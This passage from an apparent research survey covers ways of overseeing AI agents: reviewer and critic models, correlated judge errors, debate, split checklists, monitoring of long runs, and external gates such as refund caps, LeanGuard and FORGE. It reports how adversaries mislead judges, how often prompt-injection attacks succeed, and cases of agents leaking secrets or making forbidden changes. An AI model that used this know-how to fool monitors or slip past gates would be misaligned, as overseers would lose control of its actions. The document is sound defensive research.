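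On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the critic improved none of the three agents. The agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% success to 38.5% at best. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores in which the agents usually failed, the critic helped a little, and Qwen-3-8B rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot on 50 of those chores had predicted a gain. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and the interventions rescued 12% of the failing runs and derailed 56% of the runs that would have succeeded. Because so few runs would have succeeded, the rescues outnumbered the losses. At these rates, intervening helps when the agent's failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%.

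A critic more than 20 times larger predicted failure no better, and Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect prediction would have added only four to eight points. The results depended more on how well each agent coped with interruptions. The researchers recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before turning on a critic. A pilot that small can reveal a failure as severe as MiniMax's, but if only one run in ten succeeds, the estimate of *b* is based on very few runs.

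Their agents and critic were fairly weak by current standards. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the previous one. The agents completed 51% of the chains on average. In a separate test, models judged whether finished code was correct and were right 53% of the time. If a rejection always led the agent to fix wrong work and break correct work, a reviewer with that accuracy would help only an agent that was wrong nearly half the time or more.

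An outside check did better. Cuadron and Gupta ran hidden tests after each request. When one failed, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes this way, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. But the share of chains in which a working feature broke also rose, by three to nine percentage points. The tests had not flagged any correct work as wrong. The agents broke these features while making repairs, so even a reviewer that never raises a false alarm can have a *b* above zero.

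### Models that make the same mistakes

A reviewer can repair only the mistakes it notices, and it may be blind to the same things as the agent. Let the agent fail on a share *p*₁ of cases and the reviewer on a share *p*₂, and let *φ* be the correlation between their failures, which is zero when they are independent. The share of cases on which both fail is

*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)·*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

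If an agent fails on 10% of cases and a reviewer on 20%, they fail together on 2% of cases when their failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%. The correlated reviewer would miss 80% of the agent's mistakes, compared with 20% for an independent one, so the highest possible repair rate drops from 80% to 20%. At those repair rates, the share of correct proposals the reviewer can spoil before it adds more mistakes than it repairs drops from 8.9% to 2.2%.

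*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the Hugging Face questions the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so choosing the best model from a rival company may provide less independence than it appears to.

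The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a correlation and does not belong in the formula. Kohli (2026) measured *φ* itself in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Across pairs of models, *φ* ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. At that average, the two models in the example above would both fail on 6.7% of cases.

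Correlation also limits what a panel of reviewers can add. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones,

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*).

By this measure, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even the unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise *n* above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a 2026 study of ten judges, estimates that they were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

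People also disagree about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, and the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 human annotators chose, so some shared errors may be defensible readings. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain everything, since Kohli also found that the panel was equivalent to 2.0 votes when choosing the better of two responses, a different task that it got right 93% of the time.

A second model from another company can find faults that the first would miss. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model. One reviewer was the same Claude model in a fresh session. It saw the finished work but not the conversation that produced it, a procedure defined in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). The other reviewers were an OpenAI model and two Google models. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4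 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

That gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, and the cheapest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation. Song excluded one run of that self-review because nobody could confirm that its records were unedited model output. The other Claude records also lack raw output.

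### Does it help to have models argue?

Debate began as a proposal for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. A judge who could not find the flaw in an answer without help might recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, the critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. Compared with the proposer arguing alone, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, and had no effect in the other two.

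In the successful pairings, but not in the others, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. It had started to rely on the critic's opinion as evidence. Where debate worked, the judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and they rejected hardly any more of the right ones, so the repair rate rose while few additional right solutions were spoiled.

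Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in those pairings, so a single critique gives nearly the same results with less computation. As Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Rebuttals may matter more in training than in everyday review. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that extra rounds kept a deliberately weakened judge more accurate while it was used to train another model.

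Human judges seem to gain from debate in cases where models do not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, read an argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Across experiments with 507 participants, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so people went from being misled to doing somewhat better than chance. A single advocate arguing for one side made no significant difference.

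Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let groups of model judges deliberate. When all members of a group were the same model, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in mixed groups, which is a reason to vary the models on a panel even if their errors overlap.

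### Splitting a long checklist

The obvious way to check a piece of work against a hundred requirements is to send the work and the whole list to one model in one call. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) compares this with dividing the list among several calls, each of which sees all the work but only some of the requirements. Because splitting the list also uses more computation, the paper includes a third arrangement, in which a single call gets the whole list and a compute budget as large as that of all the separate calls combined.

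They measured agreement with human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The work came from legal documents, reports of clinical trials, and attempts to replicate AI research.

| Work under review | Judge | One call | One call, full budget | Split list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research replication, 116 requirements | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
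| Legal documents, full checklist | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Clinical trials, 22 questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

The extra budget made little or no difference to a single call. Akinwande and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a requirement is not met, the chance that the judge notices is

*ρ* · *g*(*B*/*n*) · *h*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of requirements in the call and *B* is its budget. The factor *ρ* is the chance that the evidence could reveal the failure at all. The factor *g* grows with the budget for each requirement, and *h* shrinks once the list is longer than the judge can handle. A bigger budget raises only *g*, while a shorter list also raises *h*. When they asked overloaded judges to report which requirements they had checked, the judges reported leaving 73% to 84% unchecked.

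Splitting the list of requirements can make up for a weaker model. On one set of replication work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with a split list, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 with the whole list. But splitting the list into single requirements is a mistake. Groups of 32 gave a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for single requirements, and used about one twenty-third as much input text, because the model has to reread the work on every call.

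Splitting the list helps only when it is too long for the judge. Stronger models gained nothing from splitting the 22 clinical questions. Splitting also didn't help with code changes that a model could check by reading each one directly, even with 64 in one call. A single call that had to fill in a table with a supporting quotation for every requirement did as well as splitting on short lists, but scored 0.17 lower at 116 requirements.

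Splitting the list of requirements also made judges harder to mislead in some tests. On one submission, an adversary got an Opus 4.8 judge to accept 30% of the unmet requirements when the judge had the whole list, compared with 4% when the list was split. The average reduction across four submissions was nine percentage points. Splitting helped less against an adversary that argued for each requirement separately. On legal documents, that adversary raised the rate of wrongful acceptance from 33% to 51% when a single call judged the whole list. Splitting the list lowered the rate to 40%, and adding a model that argued the opposite side lowered it to 16%.

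When the adversary could adapt over five rounds, it got 55% of unmet requirements accepted at least once against the split list and 39% against the opposing model. The opposing model also led the judge to reject 24% to 31% of the requirements the work met. Because it causes so many wrongful rejections, the opposing model is worth using only where wrongful approvals are common or very harmful.

### Free replacement or proof

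Most experiments on review measure how good the reviewer is. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, held the reviewer's output fixed and varied what the reviewer had the power to do. In each task, an agent had to rule out any of seven options that broke a binding rule, such as a budget and a minimum level of service for a protected group, and then choose the most beneficial of the rest. A reviewer received the same information and recommended an option.

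Ali applied each of the reviewer's recommendations in two ways. Under free replacement, the reviewer's choice always stood. Under the evidence rule, it stood only if software confirmed from the task data that the agent's choice broke the binding rule and the reviewer's did not. Two small open models acted as reviewers on 96 policy tasks and 96 tasks about selecting public projects. The table shows how many percentage points the evidence rule raised or lowered the share of final choices that were the best available.

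| Task | Reviewer | Agent's choice was already best | Agent's choice broke the rule | Agent's choice was allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policy | Mistral-Small-24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral-Small-24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

In the policy tasks, each unrestricted reviewer replaced 85 of 96 perfect choices with worse ones. At that rate, even a reviewer that repaired every mistake would do more harm than good unless the agent was wrong at least 47% of the time. The evidence rule prevented all of this damage and kept almost all of the repairs to rule-breaking choices.

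Free replacement works better than the evidence rule when the agent usually stays within the rules but chooses poorly, and the reviewer is good at choosing. The evidence rule forbids the reviewer to improve a choice that breaks no rule. In the project tasks, Mistral found the best option in 87.5% of such cases, and the evidence rule blocked all of those improvements. Among choices that broke no rule in these tasks, the evidence rule was better only if the agent was already right more than 46% of the time with Qwen as reviewer, or 68% with Mistral. In the policy tasks, the thresholds were 2% and 7%.

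The evidence rule has a clearer advantage when obeying the binding rule matters more than finding the best option. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, it raised the share of final choices that obeyed the binding rule in every combination of task and reviewer, by 1 to 28.5 percentage points.

Ali also tried simply letting the reviewer keep the agent's choice, replace it or escalate. Qwen kept all 48 perfect choices, but it also kept every choice that was allowed but not best, and 19 of the 48 that broke the rules. Mistral replaced all 48 perfect choices with worse ones. Neither model ever escalated. These results come from small models choosing from tables in which software can work out the right answer, so the percentages will not carry over to other settings. The experiment does show that giving the reviewer the option to leave a choice alone is a poor substitute for limiting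 what it can change.

An evidence requirement can also apply to how the reviewer reaches its verdict. In *FORMALJUDGE* (2026), by Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, a model extracts small facts from the agent's actions and their results, and a logic solver combines them. In their example, a user asks for a hotel in Paris starting on the day the flight arrives, but the agent books a flight arriving on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. A model reading the whole record might overlook the one-day gap, but a solver comparing the two dates cannot. Like Claude Code's classifier, the solver does not use the agent's explanations. The method can still fail if the model extracts a fact wrongly or omits a requirement.

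Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over ordinary model judges. However, they determined correctness by a vote among three other models, one of which, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main experiment. Because models often share errors, agreement with this vote is weaker evidence than agreement with people or tests would be.

### Finding the decisions that matter in a long run

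Hours of an agent's work are harder to review than a single proposal, because the record has hundreds of steps and only a few of the agent's decisions may need a person's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find those decisions. It has three sets of 100 software cases.

In the first set, Sun and colleagues deleted several conditions from a program's specification, and the reviewer had to notice which behaviours no longer had a stated reason. In the second, they changed five behaviours of each program in ways that the existing tests did not detect, for instance by marking an answer as correct if it resembled the right one. The third set uses real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The reviewer saw only what came before the objection.

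Eight models reviewed the raw record and did poorly. In the real sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Longer sessions made this worse, with three of the models averaging 67% on the shortest third of the sessions and 42% on the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then organised the record before the reviewer read it. Ordinary software, not a model, grouped each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response, linked related groups, and kept a pointer from every item to its source. All eight models got better at finding evidence in all three sets. In the real sessions, the range rose to 37–61%. On a 0-to-1 score for finding the altered code, it rose from 0.26–0.56 to 0.41–0.71. Models didn't always understand the evidence better once they had found it, and one became slightly worse at describing the decisions that users had objected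 to.

Even with the organised record, the best reviewers missed the evidence in about four of every ten real sessions. The true share of missed decisions may be higher, because the set includes only decisions that a user noticed and complained about. The hit rate also does not reflect false alarms, which matter because a person has to read each one. In five demonstrations on research tasks, the coding agent Codex reported problems such as test data leaking into training only when it had this kind of review. Because these cases were few and selected, they cannot establish how often the method works.

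### What a reviewer should see and do

A reviewer needs the user's request, the rules that apply, and the agent's actions with their results, organised so that it can trace each claim to its source. It also needs facts that the agent may not have looked up, such as whether a storage volume holds live data.

It is better not to show the second model the first agent's reasoning. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), slanted comments shifted the opinion of the first agent in a chain, and later agents inherited part of the shift without seeing the comments. Passing on only the first agent's position and confidence reduced the inherited shift by 78%, while passing on its free-form reasoning preserved most of it. The agents rarely repeated claims from the comments, so a reviewer reading the reasoning would have found no false statement to correct.

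It is less clear whether to leave out the request as well. In Song's experiment, hiding the requirements raised the two Google models' scores by two to three points and made no difference to GPT-5.4's, but Song did not test whether the gains could be due to chance. A reviewer can find a bug in a program without knowing what the user asked for, but it needs the request to spot an action that nobody asked for, such as the PocketOS deletion.

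Blocking makes sense when an action is hard to undo or when software can confirm that it breaks a rule. Wrongly blocking an action usually causes a delay, while wrongly replacing one may go unnoticed. When the reviewer relies on judgement and the agent is usually right, the reviewer should advise a person or send the proposal back rather than substitute its own choice.

Advice can hurt an agent's performance when it arrives in the middle of a task. In the HotPotQA experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, warnings alone cut MiniMax's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 36.7%, a slightly larger drop than undoing its actions caused. The results with named tests suggest that an objection is more useful to the agent when it names the fault.

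*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that reviews an agent's proposal before the agent changes a record or gives up on a customer. Code checks the facts in the tool results, and a second model answers fixed questions about the conversation. A flagged proposal goes back to the agent with the reason. On simulated telephone-support tasks, all eight agents tested improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. On airline bookings, two of the six agents got worse by that measure. The developers had already switched off one check for the airline tasks because it flagged 26% of the cases where an agent had rightly ended its attempt.

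That gate allows at most two revisions, after which the agent's next proposal goes through unchecked. This keeps a mistaken reviewer from stopping the work for good, which is reasonable for a booking that staff can correct later. A deletion should instead stay blocked when the revisions run out, until a person decides.

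## Which limits can be enforced outside the model, and what do they cost?

Code outside the model enforces a hard limit by applying the same rule to every request. This avoids the risk that a reviewing model will misjudge a refund or be swayed by a persuasive customer. But the code will also enforce a bad rule, and a strict rule can block useful work along with harmful work.

### The kinds of hard limit

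Suppose that an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop could restrict it in seven ways.

| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-action list | The agent can look up orders and request refunds, and has no other tools | It refunds the wrong order |
| Value cap | No refund exceeds $500 | Many small refunds add up |
| Rate limit | At most ten refunds go out per hour | All ten are mistakes |
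| Narrow credential | The payment key can return money to past buyers but cannot pay anyone else | A past buyer gets money they are not owed |
| Sandbox and network block | The agent's machine can reach only the shop's own servers | The agent does damage on those servers |
| Hold | Refunds above $200 wait an hour, and staff can cancel them | Nobody looks during the hour |
| Halt | All refunds stop after five refusals in ten minutes | The harm comes before the fifth refusal |

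The gate usually enforces lists, caps and rate limits. The payment provider enforces a narrow credential and the operating system enforces a sandbox, so both still work if the agent gets around the gate. In Jing's test, adding a sandbox cut the harmful-action rate from 30.8% to 7.7%.

However, an operating-system sandbox can block all email to outsiders but cannot distinguish a public summary from a leaked contract. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that records which messages and documents could have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider only if both untrusted text and secret data could have influenced it. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, an agent whose prompt forbade leaks sent secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule enforced, the agent leaked nothing in five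 trials and still sent all five harmless emails.

An allowed-action list offers little protection if the tools on it are malicious. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested ways of vetting tools on eight harmless tools and eight malicious copies that kept the original functions and descriptions. The best set of rules used each tool's description, a record of its system calls and a trial run, and judged 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Adding source-code analysis exposed more dangerous behaviour but made the rules reject more harmless tools that happened to be powerful. Vetting tools one at a time also misses risks that arise only when tools are used together, such as when an agent reads a private file and then immediately accesses the network.

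Written instructions are a weak substitute for any of these limits. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), putting the policy in the prompt sharply reduced violations, but many remained.

### How a gate decides on one refund

A customer asks for $320 back on a jacket, and the agent requests the refund. The gate then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the refund tool is on the allowed list and that the request contains one order number and one positive amount.
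2. It looks up the order in the shop's database, ignoring anything the agent or the customer has written about it. The record shows who bought the jacket, what they paid and what the shop has already refunded.
3. It applies the rules for a single refund. The order must belong to the customer who is logged in, the amount must not exceed what remains of the price, and it must not exceed $500.
4. It adds the $320 to the day's total and compares the result with a daily cap.
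5. If every check passes, it records a reservation for $320. Because the refund is above $200, it waits an hour and then sends the payment, using a credential that the agent never sees.
6. When the provider confirms the payment, the gate turns the reservation into a completed refund. If the provider reports a failure, or staff cancel during the hour, it releases the reservation.

If a check fails or the gate cannot find a required fact, no money moves and the agent receives the name of the failed rule.

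The daily cap is necessary because the $500 cap limits only single payments. Forty refunds of $500 would each pass it and cost the shop $20,000. A daily cap of $2,000 would block the fifth refund. The daily cap doesn't separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones, but it limits how much the shop can lose in a day if every decision is wrong. It should cover the last 24 hours, because if the count restarts at midnight, the agent can pay out $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

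The total must also include money that is on its way. If *S* is the sum of completed refunds, *R* the sum of reservations and *x* the new request, the gate allows the request only when

*S* + *R* + *x* ≤ $2,000.

Suppose the shop has paid out $1,500 in refunds today and another $400 is in its one-hour wait when a new request for $400 arrives. A gate that counts only completed refunds calculates a total of $1,900 and allows the request, so the day's refunds reach $2,300. A gate that also counts the reserved $400 calculates $2,300 and refuses the request.

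The software has to check the total and make the reservation in a single, uninterrupted operation, or two requests could both read the old total. Khan (2026) demonstrated this in *Token Budgets* with three agents sharing a budget of 60 units for model calls, each of which used 23 units. When the agents checked the budget before a call and recorded usage afterwards, all three calls went ahead and used 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and advance reservations, usage never exceeded the budget. But the software could only estimate usage in advance and reserved 31 units per call, so it allowed one call when two would have fitted. A refund gate avoids that waste because the exact amount is known in advance.

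Sometimes the provider never responds, and the gate cannot confirm whether the money left. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes the cautious solution of charging the full reserved amount when no better measurement exists. The drawback is that an unresolved payment uses up part of the cap until somebody checks it.

This works only if every route to the money passes through the gate. Palumbo and colleagues call this condition complete mediation, and also require that the facts supplied to the gate be true. A cap on refunds alone leaves a gap if the agent can also issue store credit. While the manager agent oversaw Anthropic's shop, discounts decreased but refunds and store credits increased. The shop needs one cap that covers every tool for giving money away, and the agent must not have its own payment credential.

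### Why blocking an action can help the task

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that a gate raised an agent's success rate, even though it takes options away. They tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. A run succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The airline's tools accept any well-formed request, so an agent can cancel a ticket in violation of the policy and see no error message. Silent mistakes of this sort made up 78% of the failures of GPT-4o mini, an older low-cost model.

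Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates in ordinary code. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage charge is right, whether the request changes the number of passengers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and by almost the same amount, from 30.8% to 43.1%, in a repeat with 750 new runs. In the first experiment, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

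Blocking a wrong change is enough when the correct outcome is to change nothing. In one task, where a customer lies to get a cancellation, agents with the gates acted correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. In other tasks, the agent learns from the refusal which rule its plan breaks while the database is still intact, so it can look for a plan that is allowed. The experiment does not separate the gain due to that explanation from the gain due to the block itself.

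About 10 percentage points of the 12.4-point gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rest came from tasks in which no gate acted, and could be due to chance. Gates should therefore help most where agents often attempt forbidden changes and the tools don't block those changes. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests, success went from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them, a difference that could also be due to chance.

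The effect persists with stronger models. Reddy and colleagues measured a rise from 61.2% to 71.6% for GPT-5.2, in a test they did not repeat. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE raised average success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. A decision typically took less than a thousandth of a second.

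The gates varied in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with the benchmark's correct solution and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42 refusals. They also removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five. Success fell by two points without the cancellation gate and rose by three to six points without any one of the others. Those differences are small, but success rose even without the passenger gate, which was right all nine times it refused. A correct refusal does not help if the agent cannot find another way to finish. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs.

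These gates also fail open, so if a gate's code crashes, the tool call goes ahead. This avoids false blocks caused by bugs and may be acceptable for baggage charges, but for payments a crash would remove the limit.

### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a gate that fails closed and whose rules can refer to earlier events. People write and review the rules in Lean, the proof language that L3M's developers also used. There are three kinds of rule:

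- **Permit:** marks a class of tool calls that may run. The gate refuses anything without a permit.
- **Requirement:** adds a condition, for instance that the order belongs to the customer.
- **Forbid:** rules out a call whatever else is true.

The gate allows a call exactly when

(at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no check ends in an error).

The condition about errors matters when data are missing. Suppose a rule forbids a second refund on an order. If the refund history fails to load, a carelessly written program finds no earlier refund and issues the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing history as an error and blocks it.

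Rules about the past use three operators. *Previous* checks whether something was true at the last relevant event, *once* whether it happened at any earlier time, and *since* whether a condition has held without a break from some event onwards. A refund rule could use *once* to require that the customer confirmed this refund within the past ten minutes, and *since* to require that they have stayed logged in since proving their identity. Each operator can be limited to one customer, conversation or order, so that reading one order does not count as having read another. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decision matches the mathematical meaning of the rules for every possible history, though the proof does not show that the rules are the right ones.

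Researchers wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench and tested five Qwen models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks. Each model attempted each task with no guard, with a guard that returned only a refusal, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

| | No guard | Guard, refusal only | Guard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
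| Success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The design guarantees the zeros, because the gate enforces the same rules that define a forbidden call. The count of 33 is a minimum, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. Those calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 unguarded runs, or 2%. The guard had so few harmful changes to prevent that it had little chance to rescue tasks, which probably explains why success did not rise as it did for GPT-4o mini.

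The overall loss of 3.8 points with bare refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of 1.8 points with feedback could be. Results varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model to a loss of 6.5 points for the largest. Feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated themselves less.

LeanGuard blocked 164 calls only because two of its rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and another 72 because of faults in the connecting software. Nearly all of the 164 were in retail, where success fell most, so the extra strictness may account for part of that drop.

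### What strict limits cost

Sankar and colleagues also tested a much stricter setting on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The agents could read the customer's records and public data but could not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The medical tasks exaggerate this second drop, because the guard refused to register patients, which blocked nearly every later step. Without them, success on harmless tasks still fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. Agents completed no harmless tasks in travel or finance, but in telecom, where such tasks rarely require changes, the success rate was almost the same, at 75.3% compared with 75.1%.

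A rule about payments can also prevent an agent from completing a legitimate task. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a rule that lets a banking agent pay only accounts that the user has named or paid before. It stopped every payment to an attacker on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where attacks had succeeded 46.5% of the time. But it also blocked a genuine payment when the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, because the account number appeared only in that file, where an attacker could also plant a false one. Success on tasks without attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks that difference is uncertain.

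More precise rules can interfere less with harmless tasks. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared FORGE's rules, which trace what influenced each action, with a stricter information-flow policy. The agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks with neither, 62.5% under FORGE's rules and 33.2% under the stricter policy. FORGE's rules reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, or about 13 points, while reducing completed harmless tasks by about 21 points. That isn't worthwhile for an agent that rarely meets an attacker, but it may be for an agent with access to a company's bank account.

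In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), instructing agents to ask before making certain changes cut violations by 13 to 17 percentage points, but it also cut goal completion by about as much.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks what a gate could achieve with perfect information. A perfect gate would never let the agent complete a forbidden sequence of actions and never interfere with a permitted one.

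Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions only for safety properties, which are rules that an agent breaks at a definite moment, by an action that nothing afterwards can put right. The gate must also be able to recognise that moment from what it has stored. The $2,000 cap qualifies because the gate can refuse the refund that would take the total over the limit. A rule against sending anything after the user withdraws access also qualifies.

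A gate outside the model cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The confirmation could still come at any later time, so there is never a point at which the agent has definitely broken the rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and the gate cannot take the money back. Refusing the payment would also stop agents that would have sent the confirmation.

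If the system can delay the payment, it can solve this problem by holding the money until the agent produces the confirmation, then releasing both. A hold can therefore enforce rules that a simple yes-or-no gate cannot. If a delay is impossible, the shop can choose a slightly different rule, such as allowing no new payment until the agent has confirmed the last one, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

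*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) analysed two models on coding tasks and found that skipped safety steps were a major source of risk. A gate cannot make an agent take a step, but it can block a later action until the agent has taken it. In one case study, Palumbo and colleagues required a security scan before a coding agent could publish its code.

#### When a rule depends on judgement

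A gate can use a database to check whether a refund exceeds $500, but checking whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly. The gate then has to accept some misses, some false blocks, or both. Ray shows that, for any miss rate the designer will tolerate, the information available to the gate sets a minimum false-block rate. Adding models or processing cannot lower this minimum without new information.

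Risk is harder to limit when an agent makes repeated decisions. If an agent takes 20 risky actions in a run and the designer wants at most a 5% chance that any of them causes harm, the designer can guarantee this by keeping the risk of each action to 0.25%. Finding a mistake later does not help when its effects are irreversible.

Ray had 23 models score 97 harmless and 35 harmful instructions, then set each model's threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a maximum miss rate. For a maximum of 5%, every threshold blocked every instruction because the sample was too small. The method had about 18 harmful examples for setting each threshold and counts the next one as a possible miss, so it cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3%. For a maximum of 10%, the threshold for Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

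A designer can limit these errors by replacing judgements with factual checks wherever possible. For example, the system can check whether a recipient is on the approved list instead of judging whether the recipient is trustworthy.

### Errors in the rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn them into code. Models often get this translation wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

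Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a model turns a company policy into rules for a gate. Their model turned the instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past the rule. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

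Simple checks caught many of these errors, for example by confirming that a rule does not block the tool needed to satisfy it and that the details it requires exist. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. A larger model made some of the same kinds of error. Yu and colleagues also replayed old conversations to see what each rule would have blocked. One rule that had passed the other checks would have blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful runs.

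With the corrected rules, the share of changes to the airline database that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The policy requires customers to confirm changes, but it is ambiguous about whether one confirmation can cover several. If it can, the first figure is 36.8%. A company has to settle questions like this before it can enforce its policy in code, because a gate will apply whichever reading the programmer chose.

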